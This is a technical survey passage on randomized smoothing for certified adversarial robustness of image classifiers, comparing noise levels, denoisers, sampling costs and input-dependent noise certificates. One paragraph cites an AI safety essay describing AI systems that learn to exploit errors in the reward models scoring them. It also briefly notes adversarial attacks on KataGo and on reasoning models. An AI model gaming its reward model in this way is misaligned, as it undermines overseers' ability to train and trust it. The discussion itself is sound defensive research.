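No noise level is best at every radius. Certified accuracy is zero above the sampling ceiling, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25, 1.60 for σ = 0.5 and 3.20 for σ = 1.0. At every radius below 1.60, σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than σ = 1.0, so σ = 1.0 helps only at larger radii, where the other two cannot certify anything. Its clean accuracy is also almost 39 percentage points lower than that of σ = 0.25.

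Classifiers tolerate more noise in ImageNet photographs. With larger networks, Sun and colleagues obtained a clean accuracy of 74.4% at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy of 52.4% at radius 1 and 0% at radius 2. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 56.0%, and certified accuracy was 37.4% at radius 1 and 24.0% at radius 2.

Cohen and colleagues attribute this tolerance to resolution. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 and divides the noise level by four, and the object usually remains recognisable. A network that sees the full image can learn to do similar averaging.

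### Teaching the base classifier to handle noise

The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but it is rarely useful for an ordinary network, because noisy images look very different from the photographs the network trained on. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed networks that had not trained on noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 0% on at least three quarters of the classes. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% to 10%.

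The simplest remedy is to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. Cohen and colleagues did this with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. With σ = 1.0, they certified 12% at a radius of 3.

Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training. They search for an adversarial example x̂ that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies, then train the base classifier on noisy copies of x̂.

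Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar attack that averages the losses of the copies instead of their probabilities, but it worked poorly. If an attacker lowers the correct class's probability on one copy in ten from 1% to 0.01%, the average loss rises by 0.46, but the average probability falls by only 0.001. Averaging the losses can therefore direct the attack toward copies that already vote for the wrong class.

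Training against the stronger attack raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably. Pre-training on small ImageNet pictures helped further, mostly at small radii.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise training | Adversarial training of the smoothed model | With pre-training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% |

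Each figure comes from the best of many models at that radius, so no single model achieves all the figures in a column. Still, the improvement is too large for selection alone to explain. Attacking the base classifier during training, as ordinary adversarial training does, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, so the training objective has to match the vote that the system will certify.

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and pass each noisy copy through a denoiser first. The proof allows any function as the base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined, so the radius formula stays the same.

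Early versions used custom denoisers. Carlini and co-workers replaced them with an off-the-shelf diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). A diffusion model generates images by removing Gaussian noise over many steps, so it is trained to denoise images at many noise levels. The developer finds the step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy copy to suit that step and uses the model to produce a clean image. This method beat all earlier certified defences at ℓ2 radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

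They removed all the noise in one step. Running the model's usual sequence of steps would take longer, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that errors build up across the steps, so the result can differ substantially from the original image. The transformer in Sun and colleagues' results had no extra training on denoised images, though such training can raise certified accuracy.

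*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second, local smoothing step after the diffusion model to make the classifier's answers on the denoised copies more consistent. It raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. Many images had therefore not been certified because the classifier's answers were inconsistent, and better base classifiers can reduce that inconsistency without changing the certificate.

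### Shrinking decision regions

A large σ can cause some errors that a better base classifier cannot prevent. Suppose the base classifier assigns the correct class to every input within a distance of 10 from a CIFAR-10 image, and a different label to every other input. The base classifier is then extremely robust at that image, since no change shorter than 10 can alter its answer. But noise with σ = 0.25 almost always has a length close to 13.9, so almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball of radius 10 and the smoothed classifier mislabels the image.

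Mohapatra and colleagues proved that bounded decision regions shrink in this way as σ grows and eventually vanish. The effect on accuracy can differ greatly between classes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise, smoothed them at the same noise level and obtained:

| σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
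| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In one comparison at σ = 1.0, accuracy was 22% on cats and 68% on ships. The mean radius of correctly classified images kept growing with σ, which makes the method look better as noise increases. The mean over all images, counting misclassified images as zero, stopped growing at about σ = 0.5.

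Mohapatra and colleagues showed that noise training does not always solve the problem, because it improves the answers on individual noisy copies rather than the vote directly. Raising the correct class's vote share from 80% to 95% for one image adds as much to average accuracy on noisy copies as raising it from 45% to 60% for another, but only the second change alters a prediction, because it crosses 50%. In some of their constructed examples, the best possible classifier for noisy copies still produces badly wrong votes.

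These class gaps were measured on fairly early networks, and a modern denoiser may narrow them. Clean accuracy was 48.0% at σ = 1.0 in the later experiments, which suggests that much of the loss in accuracy remains.

### ℓ∞ attacks and high-dimensional images

Gaussian smoothing gives much weaker guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks, because certifying an ℓ∞ budget of ε this way requires an ℓ2 radius of ε√d for an image with d colour values.

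Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 in this way, which required an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The usual budget in adversarial training, 8/255, requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified images at a radius of 1.75 only when smoothing with σ = 1.0, and then only 7.3% of them. On ImageNet, even a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 1.6.

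Other noise distributions offer little help. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if noise guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier, its typical size must grow at least in proportion to ε√d for 99% of colour values. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ε√d is 1.74, which exceeds the full colour range of 1. This figure is only a guide, because the theorem also includes a constant and a factor that depends on how clearly the top class wins. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice as d grows.

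The effect of image size is less clear for ℓ2 attacks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the largest possible ℓ2 radius falls in proportion to 1/√d. Its bound is about 5/√d times the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d, so at a fixed σ the bound stays near 5σ whatever the size of the image. The bound falls only if the developer lowers σ as d grows, as in the paper's illustration, where σ = 1/√d. If a higher-resolution photograph can tolerate the same σ, the bound gives no reason to expect a smaller radius.

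Their proposed method is useful in either case. It splits an image into two smaller ones by taking different pixels for each, smooths the two separately and adds the vote shares. If the lower bounds on the two vote shares are p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing with p = 0.9. However, each classifier receives only half of the pixels, so it may be less reliable under the same noise.

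Recording votes under a second noise distribution can also give larger certified radii. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes a method that does this and can certify ℓ2 radii that grow with √d. The paper notes that this adds computation to a procedure that already requires a lot of it.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each and one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 processor-hours at that speed. Diffusion denoisers require more computation for each copy. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with only 10,000 copies, even on a newer processor.

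A prediction takes much less computation without a certificate. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds and were right 65% of the time. Their prediction procedure abstains if the two leading classes have similar numbers of votes. It abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

An attacker can often make the system abstain by changing the input by slightly less than the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate still holds, because the smoothed classifier's true prediction hasn't changed.

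Some methods use fewer noisy copies for easy images and keep large samples for uncertain ones. At σ = 0.5, for example, forty unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5 with a 0.1% error rate. These methods have to fix their sample sizes in advance or correct their confidence bounds, because stopping whenever the votes look good would make false certificates more common.

Recent methods try to avoid most of the sampling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network on the query once and approximate its response to noise as linear. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores, which they convert into a distribution over class probabilities. They then sample from that distribution without running the network again. Certification was up to 494 times faster on small devices such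 as the Raspberry Pi 4.

Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for these certificates, but the approximation is a serious concern. Their confidence bound covers the random error in the new samples but not the difference between the approximate distribution and the network's actual votes. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.25 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14.

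They also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without training the network on noise. Mohapatra and colleagues found that real votes from networks trained without noise are usually poor. The approximation could therefore give a large radius because it overestimates the vote share, not because the classifier is more robust. Comparing the approximate shares with large samples of real votes would test this.

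*RRISE* instead trains a second model to predict the certified radius. This is faster than drawing new samples for each query, but the predicted radius can be too large for a particular image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes computing the standard certificates less often and accepting a marginal guarantee, which limits the average error rate across inputs. That may be enough to estimate a system's overall robustness, but it protects individual queries less well because the errors may be concentrated on particular kinds of image.

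### Keeping noisy copies within the colour range

Gaussian noise can push colour values outside their valid range of 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5, this happens to a mid-grey value about a third of the time and to a black value about half the time. The simplest solution is to replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This is a fixed operation on the noisy copy, so it can count as part of the base classifier, and the certificate still holds.

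Discarding noisy copies is riskier. Suppose a filter discards nine of every ten copies, and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. That class has votes from only 9% of all the copies. The proof limits how fast this 9% can change when the query moves, but the class's share of the remaining votes also depends on how many copies the filter discards, and that number can change too.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The filter keeps copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and copies above 1, which vote for class 1. For a query at −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting the remaining vote shares into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Calculating the shares out of all copies, including the discarded ones, gives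 a radius of exactly 0.1.

They also proved that the usual radius formula is safe if the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with all colour values between 0 and 1 is convex, so a developer can draw noisy copies only from the part of the Gaussian distribution inside that range and keep the usual radius. Generating ordinary noisy copies and discarding the invalid ones would be hopeless for CIFAR-10, because for a mid-grey image at σ = 0.5 only about one copy in 10⁵⁰⁹ would have all 3,072 values in range.

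Filters that keep only confident predictions generally don't have this convex shape. Khilji and colleagues tested a publicly released filter of this kind and found cases where the prediction changed within the radius the usual formula gave.

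## What smoothing at the query has to guarantee

A deployed classifier receives only a tiny fraction of all possible images. Per-query smoothing takes advantage of this by leaving the model unconstrained and concentrating computation around each query as it arrives.

### The case for working only around the query

The earlier example of a narrow strip showed that no single noise level suits both a query close to the decision boundary and one far from it. A system that chose its noise after seeing the query could get a good radius for both. Sun and colleagues found that the noise level with the largest certified radius differs substantially between CIFAR-10 test images, even with the same base classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) illustrates the benefit of varying the noise with points in a disc, where one class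 occupies a very narrow slice. It compares constant noise of 0.6 with noise that has the same average but is lower near the boundary. The varying noise corrected some mistakes near the boundary and gave larger radii far from it.

Part of this argument also appears in writing on AI safety. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, discusses reward models, which score another AI system's outputs during training. That system can learn to exploit errors in the scores, much as an attacker would. In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that a reward model only has to be accurate on the outputs the system currently produces, rather than on every input, provided that people correct it often enough. Someone replied that robustness on those outputs would be enough, but that current reward models lack even that.

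This proposal updates the reward model as training proceeds and doesn't compute anything special for each input. Separate evidence on the value of extra computation at the query is mixed. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning before they answered. In many tests the attacks' success rate fell towards zero without adversarial training for those tasks, but there were important exceptions.

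The FAR.AI essay describes a less encouraging case involving KataGo, a superhuman Go program that can search possible continuations before each move. One attack won 99% of games against KataGo without search but lost once KataGo searched 32 positions. A later attack won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million. Neither experiment used smoothing, but the KataGo result suggests that extra work at the query may not make up for a deep flaw in the underlying model.

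### Two neighbouring queries with different noise

Robustness compares the answer at x with the answer at a neighbour x′. In a per-query method, x′ gets its own smoothing. Write s(x) for the setting that the system chooses at x, such as a noise level, and G(x, s) for its answer at x with setting s. An ordinary certificate proves that

G(x′, s(x)) = G(x, s(x)) for every x′ within the radius.

The deployed system needs a different guarantee:

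G(x′, s(x′)) = G(x, s(x)) for every x′ within the radius.

The whole procedure, including the choice of setting, is a single classifier defined over all inputs. An attacker can submit any of a query's neighbours, so each neighbour is also a possible query.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. The base classifier takes a single number t and returns A when |t| is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Suppose the system uses σ = 0.1 for negative queries and σ = 1 for the rest. The table compares the radius from the usual formula, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), with the actual distance to the nearest query that gets a different answer. The vote shares are exact, so there is no sampling error.

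| Query | σ | Vote for A | Answer | Radius from the formula | Actual distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| −0.30 | 0.1 | 97.7% | A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | over 99.99% | A | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| +0.01 | 1 | 38.3% | B | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| +0.30 | 1 | 36.7% | B | 0.34 | 0.30 |

At −0.01, the formula gives a radius almost fifty times the true one. The queries at −0.01 and +0.01 get different answers, even though each lies within the radius the formula gives for the other.

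Each radius would be valid if the system used the same noise everywhere. With σ = 0.1 throughout, the answer would stay A from −0.5 to 0.5. With σ = 1 throughout, the answer would always be B, because even at the centre A gets only 38.3% of the votes. The contradiction arises because the deployed system switches between these two classifiers at 0.

Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson likewise warn in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks* that putting a varying σ(x) into the usual formula doesn't give a valid radius. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that earlier methods with varying noise had made this mistake and published certificates without a sound proof.

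### The defender sees only the altered query

In tests, researchers usually compute certificates at clean images. A valid certificate covers every altered version of that image within the radius. A deployed system receives only the query, which an attacker may already have changed.

A certificate at the altered query is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the certified radius around the received query is 0.3 and the attacker moved the original by less than 0.3, the original would have received the same answer. But this reasoning requires a certificate for the complete system. In the example, the formula gives a radius of 0.30 around +0.01, and a defender who trusted it would wrongly conclude that an original at −0.01 also gets B.

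Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, recognise that the noise may change when the input does. In the most adaptive version of their method, a small network takes the clean image and sets a separate noise level for each colour value. Their certificate assumes that the same levels apply to every altered version of that image.

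This gives a guarantee for a classifier that keeps those noise levels fixed, but the defender cannot run that classifier without knowing the original image. Hong and colleagues' prediction procedure generates the noise from the input it receives, so if an attacker has altered that input, the noise may differ from the noise in the certificate. The guarantee would apply to their procedure if a trusted camera recorded the noise levels before anyone could alter the picture. It also applies to their two simpler versions, which use the same noise pattern for every image.

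### Keeping the setting constant nearby

The most direct solution is to prove that the noise level σ doesn't change near the query. Let R be the radius from the usual formula, and let R_σ be a distance within which the system always chooses the same σ. Sun and colleagues proved that the smaller of R and R_σ is a valid certified radius. Within that distance the system behaves like ordinary randomized smoothing with a fixed σ, and the σ it chooses for inputs further away doesn't affect the certificate.

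In the example, R_σ is the distance from the query to 0, where the noise level switches. Taking the smaller of the two distances gives 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.30, which are the actual distances in the table.

R_σ is hard to obtain for photographs. Choosing from a short list of noise levels is itself a classification task, so an attacker can try to change the choice as they would a label. Sun and colleagues therefore also smooth the model that makes the choice, using one noise level for all inputs. Their design still depends on a uniformly smoothed component, but that component only has to choose the noise level, not recognise the object.

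Choosing the noise may be easier than choosing the label, because a poor choice of noise often only reduces the certified radius, whereas a poor choice of label is always an error. The combined certificate is slightly less certain when both parts rely on random sampling. If each part has a 0.05% chance of giving a false certificate, the combination has at most a 0.1% chance.

An unstable choice of noise level does no harm if every available level leads to the same answer. The system could compute a radius for each level and, if the answers agree, use the smallest. This radius is valid however the system chooses. But it can't exceed the radius from any single level, so the system would lose the benefit of choosing. The system could also combine several fixed-noise classifiers that can abstain, as *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) does.

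### Letting the setting change slowly

The system could also vary σ gradually. Suppose σ in the example rises from 0.1 at t = 0 at a rate of 1 per unit distance until it reaches 1. The answer then stays A up to about t = 0.44. The nearest different answer is 0.45 from −0.01, so the usual formula's radius of 0.48 is only slightly too large.

For images, σ has to change far more slowly, because noise with a given σ nearly always has almost the same length. On a CIFAR-10 image, that length is within about 1 of 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and of 24.9 for σ = 0.45.

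Suppose a query has σ = 0.5 and an almost identical neighbour has σ = 0.45. A base classifier could return class A for every image more than 26.3 from the query and class B for every closer image. A would then get nearly all the votes at the query, and B nearly all of them at the neighbour. The vote at the query cannot rule out such a classifier, so it cannot certify that the prediction stays the same at the neighbour, however close the neighbour is.

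Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the noise levels at the query and its neighbour have to be. The table gives the neighbour's σ as a fraction of the query's. Below these fractions, the vote share cannot certify the neighbour, however close it is to the query.

| Dataset | Vote share 90% | Vote share 99% | Vote share 99.9% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
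| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 query with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99.9%, fixed noise gives a radius of about 1.5. With varying noise, even a radius of 1 requires σ to be at least 0.477 for every image within that distance. The real requirement is stricter, because this limit accounts only for the change in noise and not for the distance between the images. A similar limit applies to how far σ may rise. *SmoothMix* (2021) also concludes that the noise must be almost constant within the certified region, and its result covers many noise distributions besides the Gaussian.

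These results describe the worst possible base classifier, and a trained network is unlikely to divide the image space into shells around a query. A certificate that used more information about the network might allow larger changes in noise. The results also don't conflict with the certificate of Sun and colleagues, which doesn't limit how much σ may differ outside the certified region. They credit this flexibility to a different method of proof, but keeping σ exactly constant inside the region is enough to allow it.

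Bergstrom and colleagues proved a certificate for noise that changes gradually. If σ never falls below σ_min and changes by at most s per unit distance, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes per unit distance by at most

L = (1/σ_min) · (1 + 2sK).

Here p is the smoothed score of a class, which is the average of the base classifier's scores rather than a count of votes. K depends on the number of colour values and on how close to 0 or 1 the scores may come. With s = 0, the formula reduces to the 1/σ of ordinary randomized smoothing.

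K is roughly the square root of half the number of colour values. With the limits that Bergstrom and colleagues put on the scores, it is about 41 for a CIFAR-10-sized image. A rate of s = 0.012 is then enough to double L, which halves the certified radius for the same scores. At that rate, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 requires a distance of about 21, three quarters of the distance from a black image to a mid-grey one. The noise can therefore differ between very different pictures but can hardly adapt to small differences between similar ones.

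### Testing without a proof

A developer can also give up the certificate and test the complete system by attacking it. The system can then adapt much more freely, but the attack has to account for how the system chooses its setting.

In the original example, σ jumps at 0. A tester who starts at −0.01 and keeps σ at 0.1 throughout the attack will find no change of answer within 0.48, although the deployed system changes its answer at 0.

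An attack that recomputes σ at every step can also fail if it follows the gradient. To the left of 0, the vote for A rises towards the centre, so an attack trying to lower it moves left, away from the jump. The gradient also doesn't reveal the jump, because σ is constant on each side of it. The attack would first find a different answer near −0.5, about 0.49 away, and the system would appear almost fifty times as robust as it is. An adaptive attack could search for a nearby input that gets a different σ, then check whether the answer changes there.

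## Certificates when the noise is chosen for each query

Images differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier with a noise level of 1.0, and no class won a majority on 43.8% of test images. When they let the system fall back to noise of 0.5 and then 0.25, that share dropped to 5.0%. Sun and colleagues also found that the best noise level varies from image to image.

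Using low noise for every query would avoid most of these failures, but the sampling ceiling would then rule out large radii. Methods that choose σ for each query differ mainly in how they keep the certificate valid for altered versions of that query.

### Remembering past queries

One solution is to fix the noise in a region around each query and store that region. Wang et al. (2021) divide the input space into balls, each with its own noise level, creating them as queries arrive. Alfarra et al. originally chose the best σ for each test image without storing anything. Súkeník et al. found those certificates invalid, and Alfarra et al. later adopted stored regions too.

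The noise is constant inside a ball, so the usual radius formula holds up to the ball's edge. But balls with different noise levels cannot overlap, so the results depend on the order of the queries. Suppose two photographs are 1.0 apart, and each could have a certified radius of 0.8 on its own. The photograph that arrives first gets 0.8, and the other gets at most 0.2. The system also has to store every ball, and it cannot process queries in parallel.

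A more serious weakness is that a certified region gives no protection until the system has processed the query that creates it. Suppose the system would answer "cat" for a clean photograph and certify a radius of 0.6, but an attacker changes the photograph by 0.3 and submits the altered version first. The system then chooses the noise for the altered version and may answer "dog". That certificate would have covered the altered version only if the clean photograph had arrived before it. Certified accuracy on clean test images is therefore not a lower bound on such a system's accuracy under this attack.

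These problems rarely show up on standard benchmarks, because the test images are far apart. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from any image of another class, so regions of radius 2 around images of different classes rarely overlap. Wang's method therefore scores well on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 45% at radius 1 and 27% at radius 2, compared with 22% and 7% for the original method of Cohen and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from better training, and the rest is close to what a system would gain by picking the best noise for each clean image.

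### A limit on how fast the noise can vary

Súkeník and colleagues wanted to let the noise change gradually, without stored regions. They first proved how little it can change. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the query, σ₁ a lower level at a neighbour, p the winning class's share of the votes at the query, and d the number of colour values. If

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < (2/d) · ln(1 − p),

then the votes at the query cannot certify the neighbour's answer, however close the neighbour is.

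For a CIFAR-10 query with p = 0.999, this gives the earlier limit that a neighbour's noise must be at least 0.953 times the query's. When the two levels are close, the noise can fall by a fraction of at most about √(ln(1/(1 − p))/d), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as images get larger.

The proof uses the base classifier that gives the neighbour the most votes for a rival class while keeping the vote share at the query fixed. If the query and the neighbour have the same noise level, that classifier has a flat boundary, as in the proof for fixed noise. If the neighbour has less noise, the rival class occupies a ball, as in the earlier example with noise levels of 0.5 and 0.45.

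Súkeník and colleagues then derived a certificate for noise that changes slowly enough. They require

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs, so that at a distance a from the query the noise lies between σ₀ · e^(−ra) and σ₀ · e^(ra). Only these two extremes matter, because any level between them is no harder to certify. The certified radius is the largest distance at which the query's class keeps its majority at both extremes, even with the worst possible base classifier.

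Their rule for choosing the noise uses D(x), the average distance from the query to its 20 nearest training images:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r · (D(x) − m)),

where σ_b is a base level and m is a constant. They reasoned that an isolated image is probably further from the decision boundary and can take more noise. Moving the query by some distance changes D by at most that distance, so the rule always satisfies the requirement.

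The CIFAR-10 experiments used r = 0.01. With this setting, σ can change by a factor of at most 1.74 even between an all-black and an all-white image, which are 55 apart. σ varied much less across real images, averaging about 0.53 with a base level of 0.5.

The gains were correspondingly small. Certified accuracy improved at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because some images could exceed the fixed-noise ceiling, but was generally lower at 0.5. Clean accuracy was 85.2%, 78.0% and 67.3% at the three levels, compared with 85.1%, 79.2% and 67.4% for fixed noise, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The gaps in accuracy between classes did not shrink.

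Súkeník and colleagues also built synthetic data to suit their rule, with one class inside a narrow cone. Varying the noise raised clean accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0% in two dimensions and from 83% to 85% in 60 dimensions, but left it at 62.3% in 400 dimensions. For ImageNet, the probabilities in the certificate were too unstable to compute. They concluded that varying the noise seems to have limited potential to improve on fixed noise, although a better rule for choosing σ might help.

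### A neural network that sets the noise

Bergstrom and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a neural network whose slope has a known limit. The smoothed classifier's constant, given earlier, is L = (1/σ_min) · (1 + 2sK), where s is the limit on the network's slope. If p and q are the two highest smoothed scores, the certified radius is

(1/(2L)) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

L depends on σ_min, the lowest noise level the network can assign to any input, not on the level at the query. Extra noise therefore increases an image's radius only if it improves the image's scores. For the same scores, the radius is never larger than it would be with fixed noise of σ_min.

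The method was tested on MNIST with a small classifier that was 98% accurate on clean images. σ_min was set to 0.65 and the slope limit to 0.5, and the noise network was trained to maximise the average certified radius. In the published curves, the method matches the accuracy of fixed noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 at small radii and the robustness of a fixed noise level of 1.0 at large radii. Certification took 9.29 milliseconds per image, compared with about 9.25 for fixed noise.

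These settings do not fit the curves. For MNIST images and the score limits used, K is about 21.5, so L is about 35. Because the scores cannot come closer to 0 or 1 than one in ten million, no certified radius could exceed 0.15. Larger radii would be possible if the trained network hardly varied the noise and the calculation used the network's much smaller actual slope. But the method would then behave much like fixed noise of about 0.65, which the comparison does not include. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that adapting the noise helped.

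Bergstrom and colleagues have not tested the method on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and they leave open how the certificate behaves as images get larger. K grows roughly with √d, so the slope limit has to fall. For an ImageNet-sized image, a slope of 0.0018 doubles L. At that slope, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 takes a distance of about 138, or 70% of the distance from a black image to a mid-grey one. The share is about the same on CIFAR-10 because distances between images also grow with √d, so larger images don't make it harder to use different noise for very different pictures.

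### Trying the highest noise first

Jeong and Shin combine several ordinary smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed noise level. Their system starts with the highest level, 1.0, and returns a class if it gets more than half of the votes. If no class does, the system tries 0.5 and then 0.25, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

Suppose that at a noise level of 1.0 "cat" gets 40% of the votes and "dog" 30%. No class has a majority, so the system moves on to 0.5, where "cat" gets 90%. An attacker could remove the majority for "cat" at 0.5, which takes a change of at least 0.64, or give another class a majority at 1.0, so that the system stops there with a different answer. Raising "dog" from 30% to 50% at 1.0 takes a change of at least 1.0 · Φ⁻¹(0.7), or 0.52. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 0.52. A change that gives "cat" a majority at 1.0 makes the system stop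 earlier but leaves its answer the same.

In general, if the system stops at level σ_k with a vote share of p, the certified radius is the smallest of

σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p) and σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j)

over all the higher levels σ_j that it passed. Here q_j is an upper bound on the vote share of any other class at that level. The noise levels can differ as much as the developer likes, because each classifier uses the same noise for every input.

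The main weakness is that the system can't correct a confident mistake at high noise, because it then never tries the lower levels. In Jeong and Shin's experiments, adding the lower levels raised clean accuracy from 48.6% to 80.5%, but it also raised the share of images with a confident wrong answer from 7.6% to 14.5%. They then added a penalty that trained the denoiser to produce more varied images when it was likely to be wrong, so that the votes would split and the system would try a lower noise level. With this penalty alone, confident errors fell to 11.4% and clean accuracy rose to 83.9%, but certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 21.7% to 19.8%.

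The system also stops at the first level with a majority, even if a lower level would give a larger radius. For example, 55% of the votes at level 1.0 gives a radius of at most 0.13, whereas 95% at level 0.5 could have given 0.82. Sun and colleagues criticise the method for this and train a separate model to choose the level.

### Dual randomized smoothing

The system of Sun and colleagues uses two smoothed models. One chooses the noise level and the other classifies the image. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

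1. Add noise of 1.0 to many copies of the query, denoise them, and let a small network vote for a classification noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0.
2. Use the vote to certify a distance R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
3. Add noise of the chosen level to fresh copies, denoise and classify them, and compute the usual certified radius R_c.
4. Return the winning class with the smaller of R_σ and R_c as its certified radius.

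If 90% of the votes in step 1 are for a noise level of 0.5, R_σ is 1.28. If 99% of the votes in step 3 are then for "cat", R_c is 1.16, which becomes the final radius because it is the smaller of the two. If only 70% of the votes in step 1 were for 0.5, R_σ would be 0.52, and the final radius could be no larger than that, however confident the classifier was.

The limit of Súkeník and colleagues does not apply here, because every input within R_σ of the query gets the same noise. The drawback is that R_σ approaches zero for queries near a jump in the noise level. Sun and colleagues also formalised the results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

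Dividing the permitted error between two votes barely reduces the classifier's certified radius. With 100,000 copies, σ = 1.0 and 99% of the votes, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288. Choosing σ well and consistently matters much more, so most of the training effort goes into the network that chooses it.

To train that network, Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's radius at the three levels, using only 100 noisy copies. They convert the radii R₁, R₂ and R₃ into target probabilities proportional to e^(R₁), e^(R₂) and e^(R₃). If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because choosing another level would reduce the radius by only 0.1. They also add a penalty to make the network's choice more consistent across noisy copies, which increases R_σ. They can then fine-tune the classifier at the levels the network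 chooses.

The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The column for fixed noise takes the best of the three levels separately at each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Best fixed noise | Dual smoothing, same classifier | Multi-scale, fine-tuned | Dual smoothing, fine-tuned |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 86.6% | 68.3% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 41.3% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
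| 1.25 | 19.5% | 12.7% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
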